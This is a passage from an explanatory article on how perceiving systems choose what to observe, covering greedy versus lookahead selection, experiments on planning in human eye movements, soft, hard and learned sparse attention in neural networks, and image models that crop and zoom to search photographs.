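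In one simulation, a small object was always next to a large one, somewhere among seven views of a room. The detector for the large object was more reliable, but the controller was rewarded only for locating the small one. Knowing exactly where the large object was would narrow the small one's location from seven views to two. Controllers that looked further ahead searched for the large object first, and they did better than both a one-step controller and a fixed sweep that used only the small-object detector.

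In Vogel and Murphy's other simulation, the camera could zoom. Zoomed out, it covered one of seven slices of the room, and its detector was right 85 per cent of the time. Zoomed in, it covered a quarter of a slice, and the detector was right 95 per cent of the time. The reward for finding the right quarter was 200, the penalty for stopping in the wrong slice was 300, and each movement or use of the detector carried a penalty of 1. The one-step controller found the right slice in about 80 per cent of runs but did not reliably find the right quarter. The three-step controller found the right slice every time and the right quarter in about 80 per cent of runs, using fewer actions, but it needed 27 seconds for each decision, compared with half a second for the one-step controller.

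The test used only 20 simulated rooms, and its conditions favoured planning. The detectors were simulated, and the controller had an accurate model of their errors. It also treated repeated readings from the same position as independent, which readings from real detectors rarely are. The simulations show that indirect search can follow from lookahead and a reward for the small object alone, but not how large the benefit would be for a real robot.

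### Movement, deadlines and access

Looks can depend on one another even when the information from them is additive. Suppose a robot searching for keys has enough battery to travel 10 metres. The keys have a 40 per cent chance of being in a cupboard 10 metres to the left and a 20 per cent chance of being in each of three cupboards 8, 9 and 10 metres to the right. A greedy selector goes left, whether it ranks cupboards by probability or by probability per metre, and finds the keys 40 per cent of the time. Going right succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Each look moves the robot and so changes how much battery the next look needs, which violates the theorem's condition on the resources each look uses.

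Deadlines have a similar effect when looks take different amounts of time. With ten minutes left, an inspector can run a six-minute scan that finds three faults on average, or two five-minute scans that find two each. The greedy choice is the six-minute scan, which finds more faults both in total and per minute, but it leaves too little time for another scan, so the inspector finds three faults on average instead of four. Krause and Guestrin describe a way to restore the 63 per cent guarantee when observations take unequal but fixed amounts of time. The method tries every possible set of three observations as a start and completes each one greedily. The computation then grows with the fifth power of the number of options, instead of the square.

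Changing the deadline is also a simple way to test whether a selector takes later looks into account. An experimenter can vary the number of looks left while keeping the scene, the belief and the goal fixed. In the XOR problem, C is the best choice with one look left, and A or B is best with two. A greedy selector chooses C in both cases, while a far-sighted one chooses C only when one look is left.

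Some observations become possible only after an earlier step. The salad-making robot can't see the knife until it has moved the bowl. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from diminishing returns and from the benefit of adapting to results. The planner that fails in the paper can revise its plan after every observation, but if the decisive observation lies beyond its planning horizon, the step that would make that observation possible appears to have no value.

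### Four kinds of selector

The selectors in these examples form a ladder, ordered by how the system takes account of later looks.

| Selector | What it does when it chooses | XOR, one look left | XOR, two looks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Follows a preset recipe without estimating what a look is worth | Whatever the recipe specifies | Whatever the recipe specifies |
| Greedy selector | Scores each look by its immediate result | C | C |
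| Learned multi-step policy | Maps the current situation to a look, using a rule that training shaped by later results | C, if training covered this case | A or B |
| Lookahead planner | Represents possible sequences of looks and compares them | C | A or B |

A fixed rule can be elaborate, and it can suit its task well if the designer anticipated the conditions. A greedy selector, unlike a fixed rule, estimates what each look would achieve now. Neither method accounts for later looks unless a designer has built them into the rule or the selector's score.

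A learned multi-step policy takes account of later looks because it was trained to do so. For example, Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani trained their network on records that already contained every measurement, so choosing a measurement only uncovered a stored value, and the training procedure could trace how each early choice affected the final error and the total cost. When the network runs, it receives the measurements made so far and outputs a probability for each possible next step. On CUBE-NM it learned to read the context first. Training does not always find such a policy. Of the four methods whose choices Schütz and colleagues plotted on CUBE-NM, only one learned to read the context consistently, and it did not always do so first.

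A stored plan computed by another program belongs on the same rung, since it too makes no comparison when it runs. Krause and Guestrin proposed computing a temperature sensor's whole conditional plan in advance and loading it onto the sensor, which would then find its next reading time with a single table lookup.

A lookahead planner makes the comparison itself each time it chooses, which makes it adaptable but slow. If it runs out of time, it can do worse than a simpler planner. Sengupta found that a three-step search with a tight limit on computation scored 38 percentage points below a two-step search on one test, because the program fell back on the greedy choice whenever it reached the limit before fully evaluating at least one three-step option. Falling back on the completed two-step result instead solved the problem.

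Goal-sensitivity is a separate matter on every rung, as it was for the cropping programs.

A table can reproduce a planner's choices, so far-sighted behaviour alone does not distinguish a planner from a learned policy. For the XOR problem with two looks, a table with only two entries matches the planner in every possible run: look at A first, then look at B whatever the result. Even a greedy selector can look far-sighted if its designer chose the right score, as Sengupta's did when it selected the context first. A trained network without search code could still be planning, since it may have learned to compare futures within its layers. Determining whether it plans requires evidence about its internal activity.

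How a system behaves in unfamiliar situations gives some evidence of whether it plans. Vogel and Murphy point out that a stored policy may have the robot search for the large object first because that usually works. If the robot has been tracking the small object and knows roughly where it is, the robot should go straight there instead. A planner working from its current belief would do so, but so would a stored policy that covered this case.

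Response time is also weak evidence of whether a system is planning. Vogel and Murphy suggest saving each decision with the belief that led to it, so the controller can reuse the decision when the same belief recurs. Such a controller would begin as a planner and rely more and more on stored decisions, but its choices would not change.

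## Whether human eye movements are planned

Researchers have measured human gaze more closely than any other form of active perception. About three times a second, people make a quick eye movement, called a saccade, to bring a new place onto the fovea, the small central area of sharp vision. The pauses between saccades are called fixations. Where people look depends on what they want to know. Alfred Yarbus reported in 1967 that people given different tasks looked at different parts of the same picture. It is harder to tell whether people also plan ahead, choosing one fixation for the sake of the next, because a greedy selector, which considers only the immediate benefit of each fixation, often makes the same choices as a planner.

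### The ideal searcher

In *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, Najemnik and Geisler (2005) worked out how a searcher with human eyesight should move its eyes, then checked whether people do the same. The task was to find a small striped patch at one of 85 places in a disc of visual noise 15 degrees wide (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree).

Their model, the ideal searcher, needs to know how well the observer can see the target away from the centre of gaze. Najemnik and Geisler measured this by showing the target at known places while the observer stared at a fixed point. The result is a visibility, d′ᵢₖ, for a target at place i when the eye is at place k. During each fixation the model receives a noisy reading, Wᵢₖ, from every place at once. It gives more weight to readings from places it can see well, and its belief that the target is at place i after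 T fixations is

pᵢ(T) ∝ prior(i) × exp[ Σ d′ᵢₖ² × Wᵢₖ ]

where the sum runs over the fixations so far. If one place is probable enough, the search stops. Otherwise the model scores every possible next fixation k:

score(k) = Σ pᵢ(T) × P(correct | target at i, next fixation at k)

This sum over the 85 places gives the probability that the model would identify the right place after one more fixation, and the eye moves to wherever this probability is highest. The best spot is often between two likely places, where both are fairly visible. Sometimes it is in an unlikely region not yet inspected, because ruling that region out helps most in finding the right place.

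The ideal searcher makes the best use of only the next fixation, though such moves can look far-sighted. It is the one-step model that Ahmad and Yu called Greedy MAP, and *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) also describes it as planning one gaze shift at a time.

Najemnik and Geisler were themselves the two main observers, and they found the target in nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher. They easily beat a simulated searcher that looked at random places, even one that never looked at the same place twice. But a simpler searcher, which always looked at the place most likely to contain the target, needed only half a fixation to two fixations more than the ideal one. Fast search is therefore weak evidence that people compute anything like the score above. The pattern of fixations is better evidence, because both the people and the ideal searcher fixated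 most densely in a ring about 5 degrees from the centre of the disc, while the simpler searcher did not.

### A task that rewards looking ahead

In 2019, Hoppe and Rothkopf published the most direct test of whether people plan their eye movements. Sixteen people searched irregular shapes and reported whether each contained a target, which was present in half the trials. The target became visible only if it lay within 6.5 degrees of where the person was looking. The display showed the shape's texture inside that circle, so people could see how much each fixation covered. Once the target was visible, they detected it 98 per cent of the time.

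The time limit was either about 250 milliseconds, enough for one fixation inside the shape, or about 550, enough for two. Each person did four blocks of 100 trials, and the limit stayed the same within a block, so people knew how many fixations they would get.

In this task the chance of finding the target is proportional to the area searched. A one-step observer puts its first fixation wherever the circle covers the most area, whether or not a second fixation will follow. A planning observer with two fixations picks the pair that together cover the most area. Suppose a thin shape is 26 degrees long and slightly wider in the middle. The one-step observer looks at the middle first, which leaves 6.5 degrees unsearched at each end. Its second fixation can cover only one end, so just under a quarter of the shape stays unsearched. The planning observer looks at the centre of one half and then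 the other, and covers the whole shape. Its first fixation covers slightly less than the one-step observer's, so it would look like a mistake to anyone who judged it alone.

Hoppe and Rothkopf generated many shapes by computer and chose four. On two of them, the observers made the same first fixation. On the other two, the planning observer looked somewhere else first when it had time for a second fixation. The experiment therefore tested for lookahead by changing only the number of fixations available.

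People's first fixations shifted with the time limit on the two shapes where planning predicted a shift, and did not shift significantly on the other two. The shifts were in the predicted direction but slightly smaller than predicted. Hoppe and Rothkopf compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises adjustable parameters. They treated a difference of more than 4.6 as decisive, and the planning observer scored better than the one-step observer by 139. Both models included a penalty for long saccades, the blur of peripheral vision and the eye's tendency to land short of its target. Even a planning observer with no fitted parameters scored better than the best one-step observer, by 59.

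Earlier experiments showed that people take longer to begin a longer series of saccades, which suggests that they prepare several in advance. But a person can prepare two saccades together after choosing each one greedily. Hoppe and Rothkopf's result is stronger evidence of planning because the prospect of a second fixation changed where people looked first.

People planned ahead even though doing so could add only modestly to the area they covered. Because area covered has diminishing returns, a one-step observer with two fixations always covers at least 75 per cent of the area that the best pair would.

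The experiment tested a horizon of only two fixations. It also can't show whether people would have revised the second fixation based on what the first revealed. They needed the second only when they had found nothing with the first, so an open-loop plan would have produced the same data.

### Where people choose badly

Other experiments have found people failing at easier choices. *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (Morvan and Maloney, 2012) allowed observers one saccade per trial. The observer saw three grey squares in a row and looked at one. A white dot then appeared in the left or right square, and the observer had to say whether it was near the top or the bottom. When the squares are close together, the middle is the best place to look, because the observer can see where the dot is on either side. When they are far apart, it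 is better to pick a side. The observer is then right almost every time if the dot appears there and half the time if it doesn't, or about 75 per cent overall. So the observer should switch from the middle to a side once accuracy from the middle drops below about 75 per cent.

Morvan and Maloney measured each person's eyesight and calculated the distance or square size at which that person should switch where they looked. Four people faced varying distances and two faced varying square sizes, but all of them kept to much the same mix of choices throughout. This reduced their expected winnings by 9 per cent on average. When told where to look, they earned as much as the model predicted.

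Planning can't explain the failure to switch here, because a single saccade leaves nothing to plan, and a greedy selector with an accurate model of its own eyesight would have switched. Hoppe and Rothkopf suggest that some other searchers were planning, and looked poor because researchers compared them with a one-step ideal.

The same weakness appears in throwing and memory tasks. Clarke and Hunt (2015), in *Failure of intuition when presented with a choice*, repeated the eye-movement task with twelve people and got much the same result. They then had twelve others throw beanbags at hoops, choosing where to stand before learning which of two hoops was the target. These people had already made 144 practice throws, which gave them ample opportunity to learn how accurate they were. Another twelve chose whether to memorise one or both of two numbers without knowing which they would have to report.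 Nobody in these three groups switched strategy at the right point, and most did not adjust to the difficulty at all.

Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt (2017), in *Human visual search behaviour is far from ideal*, used a display in which half the screen was so easy that people could tell from the centre whether the target was there, so looking at that half gained them nothing. Yet the 14 participants directed on average about half their fixations to it, and in trials without a target each of these fixations added about 360 milliseconds. Individuals differed widely, with one person searching almost ideally and two others coming close. Nowakowska and colleagues wondered whether the rest lacked motivation. But in a 2019 study, *Inefficient Eye Movements*, turning the task into a game improved how people carried it out but not their choice of fixations.

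The experiment in *Very Slow Search and Reach* rewarded planning ahead. People had to find and touch a target among six objects, four in one cluster and two in another. The best strategy was to start moving the hand towards the larger cluster while the eyes checked the smaller one, because two fixations were then enough to establish which side the target was on. People did not search in that order.

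### What differs between the tasks

Hoppe and Rothkopf's participants could see how much a fixation would cover, whereas Morvan and Maloney's had to know how quickly their own vision deteriorates away from the fovea. Clarke and Hunt have some evidence that this uncertainty matters. In their fourth experiment, twelve people chose a chair before learning which of two beanbags they would have to pick up. A beanbag was either within reach or not, and all twelve chose correctly. People may compare options well when they can see what each will achieve, but rely on habit when they would have to estimate their own chances of success.

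The time people have to choose where to look may also matter. Hoppe and Rothkopf showed each shape for 750 milliseconds before people could start. In *Efficient Saccade Planning Requires Time and Clear Choices*, Ghahghaei and Verghese (2015) gave five observers 900 milliseconds in total to find an unknown number of targets among six patches, some much noisier than others. Only the noisy patches were worth looking at, because people could identify the others while looking at the centre. Verghese had found in 2012 that people tend to look at probable targets instead, which can waste most of their fixations. When each patch has an 83 per cent chance of being a target, this strategy does worse than looking at random, because it mostly confirms what the observer already believes.

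Ghahghaei and Verghese made the clear patches even clearer, then also asked observers to wait 200 milliseconds before moving their eyes. Some observers chose better, while others made as many saccades as they could and were barely selective. Across the experiments, better choices went with slower first saccades. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Morvan and Maloney found no link between how long people took and how well they chose.

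A poor choice of where to look may also be a reasonable way to save effort. Zhou and Yu (2021), in *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy*, repeated the search for a patch in noise with ten volunteers. A model that maximised information from the next fixation made more long saccades than people did. It matched people better once Zhou and Yu added a preference for short saccades, some error in where the eye lands, and a memory of only about eight fixations. The model typically found the target in seven or eight fixations with or without these limits, so people lose little by avoiding long saccades and forgetting where they looked a while ago. Zhou and Yu suspect that Najemnik and Geisler came closer to the ideal because they had far more practice.

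Penalties added to a model after the fact need independent support, and Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe a case with some support. People watching two places for a brief event behaved as if each extra gaze shift had to raise the chance of detection by about 1.55 percentage points. With that one penalty included, the model also predicted how their timing would change as they learned, without further adjustment.

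The simplest explanation for why people search well is that they follow rules of thumb. Morvan and Maloney suggest that people who habitually look at the middle of a cluster would often land near the ideal searcher's choice without any calculation. Nowakowska and colleagues point out that drawing each saccade at random from a stock of habitual movements can produce fairly efficient search, if evolution and experience have shaped the stock. Such rules don't readily explain why the location of the first fixation changed with the time limit in Hoppe and Rothkopf's experiment.

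### Planned glances and planned routes

Studies of everyday movement find that people plan further ahead, but mostly for moving the body rather than the eyes. Rothkopf and Hayhoe report that people crossing rough ground look about a second and a half ahead, and that their paths reflect plans of at least five steps. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, people in virtual mazes moved their eyes along the route they were about to take, especially in complicated mazes. Their gaze served a plan for walking, which doesn't show that they chose each glance with later glances in mind.

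The evidence supports shallow planning of eye movements. When people have exactly two fixations and can see what each will cover, they choose the first with the second in mind. Rothkopf and Hayhoe leave open how many gaze shifts ahead people can plan and under what conditions they do so. In longer searches, a one-step rule with a penalty for effort describes people's behavior fairly well, though some people do worse than the rule.

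The data also don't show that people compare possible second fixations at the moment of choosing, because a learned multi-step policy could take the time limit into account too. *Modeling Adaptive Visual Search in Semantically Hierarchical Layouts* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for searching screen layouts, and counts the time each saccade takes as a negative reward. Its premise is that a well-trained policy will behave roughly as people do, however people acquired theirs. Hoppe and Rothkopf's participants had only about a minute of practice, which is little time to learn a policy from scratch. But they may already have had a general habit of dividing a shape in two when they have two looks, and they could have learned about the four shapes that were repeated over 400 trials. Using a new shape on every trial would rule out learning about particular shapes, but not the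 general habit.

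## Attention as weighting and attention as choice

A person who looks at one place can't look elsewhere at the same moment. Attention in neural networks usually has no such limit, because it reads every input and weights some more heavily than others, though some versions do select among inputs. The difference matters because a language model applies attention in most of its layers for every token. If all of that attention counts as sensing actions, these models already make a very large number of choices about what to observe, and training might push them to plan those choices.

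### Soft attention

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. In each attention layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the current token needs, a key represents what a token offers, and a value is the information that the token passes on. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defines the calculation as

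Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each key matches the query, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √dₖ stops keys with many entries from producing very large scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values using these weights.

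Suppose there are three tokens, dₖ is 4, and the query's products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by 2 gives the scores in the table. Each value here is a single number.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.89 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 30 | 2.70 |

The output is about 14.2. Every token contributes to it, including the third.

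This is also why soft attention is easy to train. Training computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Raising the third token's score from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by about 0.15. If a higher output would have reduced the error, the gradient shows that this score should rise. The gradient provides this information for every token at once, so training doesn't require trying out alternatives.

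### Hard attention and the glimpse network

Hard attention selects some inputs and ignores the rest at that step. A hard version of the example could pick one token at random, using the weights as probabilities, and output 10, 20 or 30. *Dynamic Computational Time for Visual Attention* (2017) describes the same distinction in computer vision: soft models represent attention as continuous measures of importance, while hard models represent it as actions in a POMDP.

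*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) presents an early and influential hard attention model. The network never receives the whole image at full resolution. At each step it receives a small patch around one location (a glimpse), combines it with information from earlier glimpses, and outputs the next location. After a fixed number of glimpses, it classifies the digit in the image. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and earlier steps receive no reward.

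Ordinary gradients can't train this network's choice of location. They would have to measure how the answer would have changed if the glimpse had landed slightly elsewhere, but the network sampled one location and saw only that patch. Mnih and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient estimator that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The network makes M attempts, and training adjusts it in the direction

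∇J ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | history) × (R − b)

Here J is the expected reward, and π(uₜ | history) is the probability the network assigned to the action it took at step t of attempt i. R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline, usually the network's prediction of the reward. As with the crops of the workshop photograph, every step of an attempt shares the credit or blame for the result, so the estimate is noisy, though correct on average. Only the choice of location needed this method, because the correct digit was known during training and ordinary gradients could train the rest of the network.

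In experiments by Mnih and colleagues, a network given one random 8-by-8 patch of a 28-by-28-pixel image misclassified 43 per cent of digits. With six glimpses the error fell to 1.29 per cent, about the same as the 1.35 per cent of a simple network that processed the whole image. On larger images cluttered with fragments of other digits, eight glimpses gave an error of 10.8 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for a convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) that processed the whole image. Mnih and colleagues also trained a network to catch a falling ball in a simple game. It learned to follow the ball with its glimpses, although it was rewarded only for catches.

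This training can produce a multi-step policy, and Mnih and colleagues contrast their method with earlier systems that chose greedily. Their experiments show that the network learned useful places to look. But the experiments included no greedy version of the same network, so they do not show whether it learned to consider later observations when choosing where to look.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) compared soft and hard attention in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A network converted each photograph into 196 lists of numbers, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid, and the system gave the cells new weights before each word. The soft version took a weighted average of all the cells, while the hard version treated the same weights as probabilities and sampled one cell. The soft output is therefore the average of the hard output over many samples.

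The hard version again needed a rule equivalent to REINFORCE, with a reward based on the probability of the correct caption. To reduce the noise, Xu and colleagues subtracted a running average of past results and, for about half of the images, replaced the sampled cell with the weighted average. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, the hard version scored higher than the soft version on one measure of caption quality (25.0 against 24.3) and lower on another (23.0 against 23.9). Choosing a single cell made training harder and brought no clear benefit.

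### Learned sparse attention

In soft attention, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reads the whole cache for each new token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Learned sparse attention adds a small selector, called an indexer, that picks which cache entries the main attention will read. *HyScale* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several production models that use learned sparse attention, including GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3.

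The best-known indexer comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, gives its score for an earlier token s, when the current token is t, as

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over several small units called heads. The current token supplies a query q and a weight w for each head, and the earlier token supplies one key k for all heads. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. With two heads weighted 0.5 and 1, a token whose query-key products are 3 and 1 scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5, and a token whose products are −2 and 0.8 scores 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The indexer keeps the highest-scoring tokens (2,048 in this model), and the main attention applies softmax only to those. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LongCat Sparse Attention* that the main attention skips about 98.4 per cent of a 128,000-token text for each query.

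This top-k step blocks gradients. Suppose the indexer scores the three tokens of the earlier example 2.5, 1 and 0.8, and keeps the top two. The main attention averages the first two values and outputs 12.7. Raising the third token's score to 0.9 changes nothing, because it still comes third. Raising it to 1.1 puts the third token in place of the second, and the output jumps to 12.4. The output is flat on either side of the jump, so its gradient with respect to the indexer's scores is zero. The next-token prediction error, which trains the rest of the model, therefore can't train the indexer to select tokens.

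DeepSeek instead trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. In a warm-up stage, the model attends to every token and its parameters stay frozen, while the indexer learns to match the main attention's weights, summed over heads. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p / q), which is zero when the indexer's distribution q equals the main attention's distribution p. In the example, p is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and applying softmax to the indexer's scores gives a q of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. Training on this loss would therefore raise the second token's score and lower the other two.

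After a warm-up on 2.1 billion tokens, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained the whole model on a further 944 billion. The indexer learned only from imitation, and the rest of the model learned only from predicting text. In this stage, the imitation loss covered only the tokens that the indexer selected, so it did not directly correct the indexer for wrongly omitting a token.

### Comparing two ways to train an indexer

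In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with the language-modelling loss, the usual objective of predicting the next token, for training an indexer that selects blocks of 128 tokens. Gradients from the language-modelling loss can't pass through top-k selection, so they gave the indexer a small attention output of its own and added it to the layer's output. The indexer's queries and keys then affected the prediction directly and so received gradients. They trained pilot models with 10.5 billion parameters in three ways and compared each with a model that used full attention.

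| Training signal for the indexer | Ability on short texts | Retrieval from long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling loss | preserved | poor |
| Imitation of the main attention | reduced | improved |
| Both | best balance | best balance |

Lai and colleagues attribute the poor retrieval to the lack of direct pressure to select relevant blocks. They attribute the weaker results on short texts to the loss of the indexer's extra output, which had given the model more capacity. Their final recipe uses imitation alone, because a warm-up with full attention made the extra output unnecessary. In a later comparison, models with and without the extra output differed only slightly, and neither was consistently better.

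This ablation doesn't show that a task's own loss trains selection poorly, because no version received a signal about whether a different selection would have led to a better prediction. The language-modelling loss trained the indexer's queries and keys to produce a useful extra output, and the selection step only reused them. Providing such a signal would have required something like REINFORCE, or a way to make the selection gradual.

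Choosing tokens by content helped the model predict text from agent tasks. Its predictions were less accurate when Lai and colleagues replaced the indexer with a fixed rule that selected the same number of tokens from the first block and the most recent text.

### A choice remade at every token

The indexer selects again for each new token, which means scoring the entire preceding text every time (Park and Hwu, 2026, *AttentionIndex*). A token it omits at one step can return at the next as long as its cache entry is kept, but deleting that entry is permanent.

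Some newer designs weaken this guarantee. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compresses each group of neighbouring tokens (four in the Flash version) into one entry before selection. Some detail may therefore be lost before the indexer runs, and a later selection can't restore it from the compressed entry.

Rescoring everything is also slow. Park and Hwu found that selection took 53 to 58 per cent of the time two production models needed to process a million-token prompt. Engineers have responded by selecting in two stages, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes a hierarchical indexer. Another method, HiSA, first ranks blocks of neighbouring tokens by their average keys, then scores individual tokens only in the best blocks, so it cannot select an important token in a rejected block at that step. With the number of candidates fixed, HiSA recovered 84 per cent of the full indexer's choices on one benchmark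 when the text was 16,000 tokens long, but 42 per cent at 256,000 tokens. Park and Hwu group similar keys instead of neighbouring ones, which recovered 10 to 17 percentage points more at nearly the same speed. In both methods the first stage limits what the second can choose, but only until the next selection.

A model can also state in words what it will read. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) split long texts into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. They prompt the model to write a tag naming the segments it needs, and the software then hides the other segments until the model writes a closing tag. The model can return to the full text at any time.

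Across 15 tasks, this reduced the number of tokens that Gemma-4-31B attended to by 46 per cent, while accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.1 per cent. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the number fell by 20 per cent and accuracy from 84.9 to 82.8 per cent. When Ho and colleagues used the same prompt but hid nothing, average accuracy did not fall, so the drop came from what the models left unread. The 15 tasks also favoured the method. On six other sources, it lowered accuracy or made the models attend to more tokens.

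### Training attention weights on reward

*Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps soft attention but treats its weights as a policy. The method extends GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times (eight in this paper). Each response earns reward for a correct answer and for following the required format. A response's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

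For each token the model generated, Li, Qu and colleagues take the attention weights in the last layer, average them over the heads, and treat the result as a distribution over all earlier tokens. They then add a second loss to the usual one:

L = E[A × D(p_new ‖ p_old)]

p_old is the distribution in the version of the model that generated the response, and p_new is the distribution in the version being trained. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much the two differ. Minimising L keeps attention close to the pattern that accompanied the response if the response was better than average (A is positive), and pushes attention away from that pattern if it was worse (A is negative).

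They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and video, and compared the result with GRPO alone. The added loss gave higher scores on all eight image benchmarks and on six of seven video benchmarks. Five of the 15 are:

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large images) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
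| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| NExT-QA (events in videos) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from lectures) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

Part of the gain over GRPO comes from avoiding harm, since GRPO alone made the model worse than the original on three of these five benchmarks. The advantage on V* grew from 1.6 points with up to 512 visual tokens per image to 6.3 points with up to 2,048, as one would expect if the method helps the model find relevant detail. A version that answered without written reasoning still beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks.

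"Policy" is too strong a word for what this loss does. By the paper's formula, the loss has zero gradient when the new and old distributions are the same, so it can't pick out a better place to attend. It takes effect only after other updates have shifted the weights, and then it resists the shift if the response was good and extends it if the response was bad. The model also never samples an attention pattern the way the glimpse network samples a location. Its patterns differ between responses only because it sampled different words.

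### Three tests for an action

Attention looks most like a sensing action when the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the system leave something unread?
- Does the choice limit what the system can choose to read later?
- Does training judge the choice by a later reward?

Three conditions affect whether planning would help or emerge. If the system reads everything, it has no observations to select. If a choice leaves all later options open, selecting greedily does little harm. If there is no later reward, training does not directly favor far-sighted choices.

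| Case | Something unread? | Limits later reading? | Later reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | no | no | only if the whole model gets reinforcement learning |
| Glimpse network | yes | yes, the number of glimpses is fixed | yes |
| Hard attention for captions | yes, though the selector reads every cell | no | yes, from the whole caption |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax indexers | yes, for that token | no, while the cache is kept | no, the indexer learns by imitation |
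| Segments named in text | yes, until the closing tag | only until the closing tag | no |
| Reinforced Attention Learning | no | no | yes |

Only the glimpse network clearly passes all three. A mistake also matters most for this network, because each wasted glimpse leaves one fewer for finding the digit.

The indexers are harder to classify than the table suggests. Reward can affect them indirectly, since DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning with sparse attention switched on. Rewarding final answers changes the main attention, and an indexer that keeps imitating it may copy patterns that happen to be far-sighted. The indexers can also be goal-sensitive without any reward of their own. Their queries come from the current token's internal state, which can reflect the user's question, so a different question can make them select different parts of the same text.

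Short-sighted selection may also have some lasting effect even when the cache is intact. What the model reads now affects the words it writes and the information it stores with the current token, and later tokens can use both. Ho and colleagues cite earlier findings that the internal states of language models contain information about future tokens. But the model can usually read later what it missed earlier, so planning the order of reading would bring little benefit.

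The written tags could change category most easily, because they are ordinary output. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the models followed a prompt and had no special training for the task. But training such a model with reinforcement learning on its final answers would also train its choices of what to read. This would not require a new estimator, because reinforcement learning for language models already treats each written token as an action.

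### The case for treating soft attention as an action

Li, Qu and colleagues call a model's attention over its prompt an "information-gathering policy", and there are good arguments for that view. The weights must add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token takes it from the others. In a long text, most tokens receive so little weight that they have almost no effect on the output. Hard attention samples from the weights and soft attention uses them to compute an average, but both can use identical weights, as they did in Xu and colleagues' captioning system, so it may seem arbitrary to call only the sampling an action. Layers also work in sequence, so what one layer gathers determines the next layer's queries.

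These arguments show that soft attention allocates a scarce resource, influence on the output, but not that it forgoes observations. A token with a weight of 0.001 still contributes to the gradient during training, and it can have a weight of 0.9 in the next layer or at the next token. A glimpse network that has used its last glimpse can't observe anything it missed. Soft attention therefore lacks most of what makes planning worthwhile for a sensor, even if "internal action" is a reasonable name for it.

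The three tests apply to attention, not to the whole network. A transformer that compared possible futures within its layers would be a lookahead planner even if it read every token and its attention failed all three tests.

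## Image models that zoom, crop and search

When an image model crops a picture, it writes its choice of region as ordinary output, so reinforcement learning can train that choice directly, as it could with written tags that name segments of a text. Researchers can also easily test whether the model used the region it selected, by intercepting the request and returning a different crop.

### One search, step by step

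Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, give an example that they wrote by hand to demonstrate a good search. The question asks for the first line of English text on the right side of a wooden wall. The model receives the question and the whole photograph, in which the letters are too small to read. It writes a few sentences about where the text probably is, then this call:

`grounding([0.45, 0.3, 0.65, 0.6], source="original_image")`

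The numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle, as fractions of the picture's width and height. Software cuts out the rectangle, which covers 6 per cent of the photograph, and adds it to the context window as observation 1. The next call takes a strip of observation 1, from 25 to 50 per cent of the way down, but it is too far up and cuts off part of the text. The model returns to observation 1 and requests a strip from 35 to 55 per cent of the way down. This crop covers about 1 per cent of the original photograph and shows the words "Meeting Room". The model then writes its answer instead of another call.

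The original picture stays available after a poor crop, but the crop uses up one of a limited number of calls and some of the context window.

Mini-o3, the model that Lai, Li and colleagues trained partly on such demonstrations, can search for much longer. In a photograph of a lakeside village, it took 18 turns to find a road sign and read the number 30. It also makes mistakes that more zooming doesn't fix. Asked about the hat of a child in a yellow shirt, it zoomed in on a child in a white shirt and gave the wrong colour.

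### From scripted search to "thinking with images"

In 2024 Wu and Xie published V*, a guided search method, and a benchmark of the same name, which has 191 questions about small details in large photographs. Systems of that period used separate object detectors or scripted workflows, and *InSight-doc* (2026) describes their searches as typically limited to a single, rigid round.

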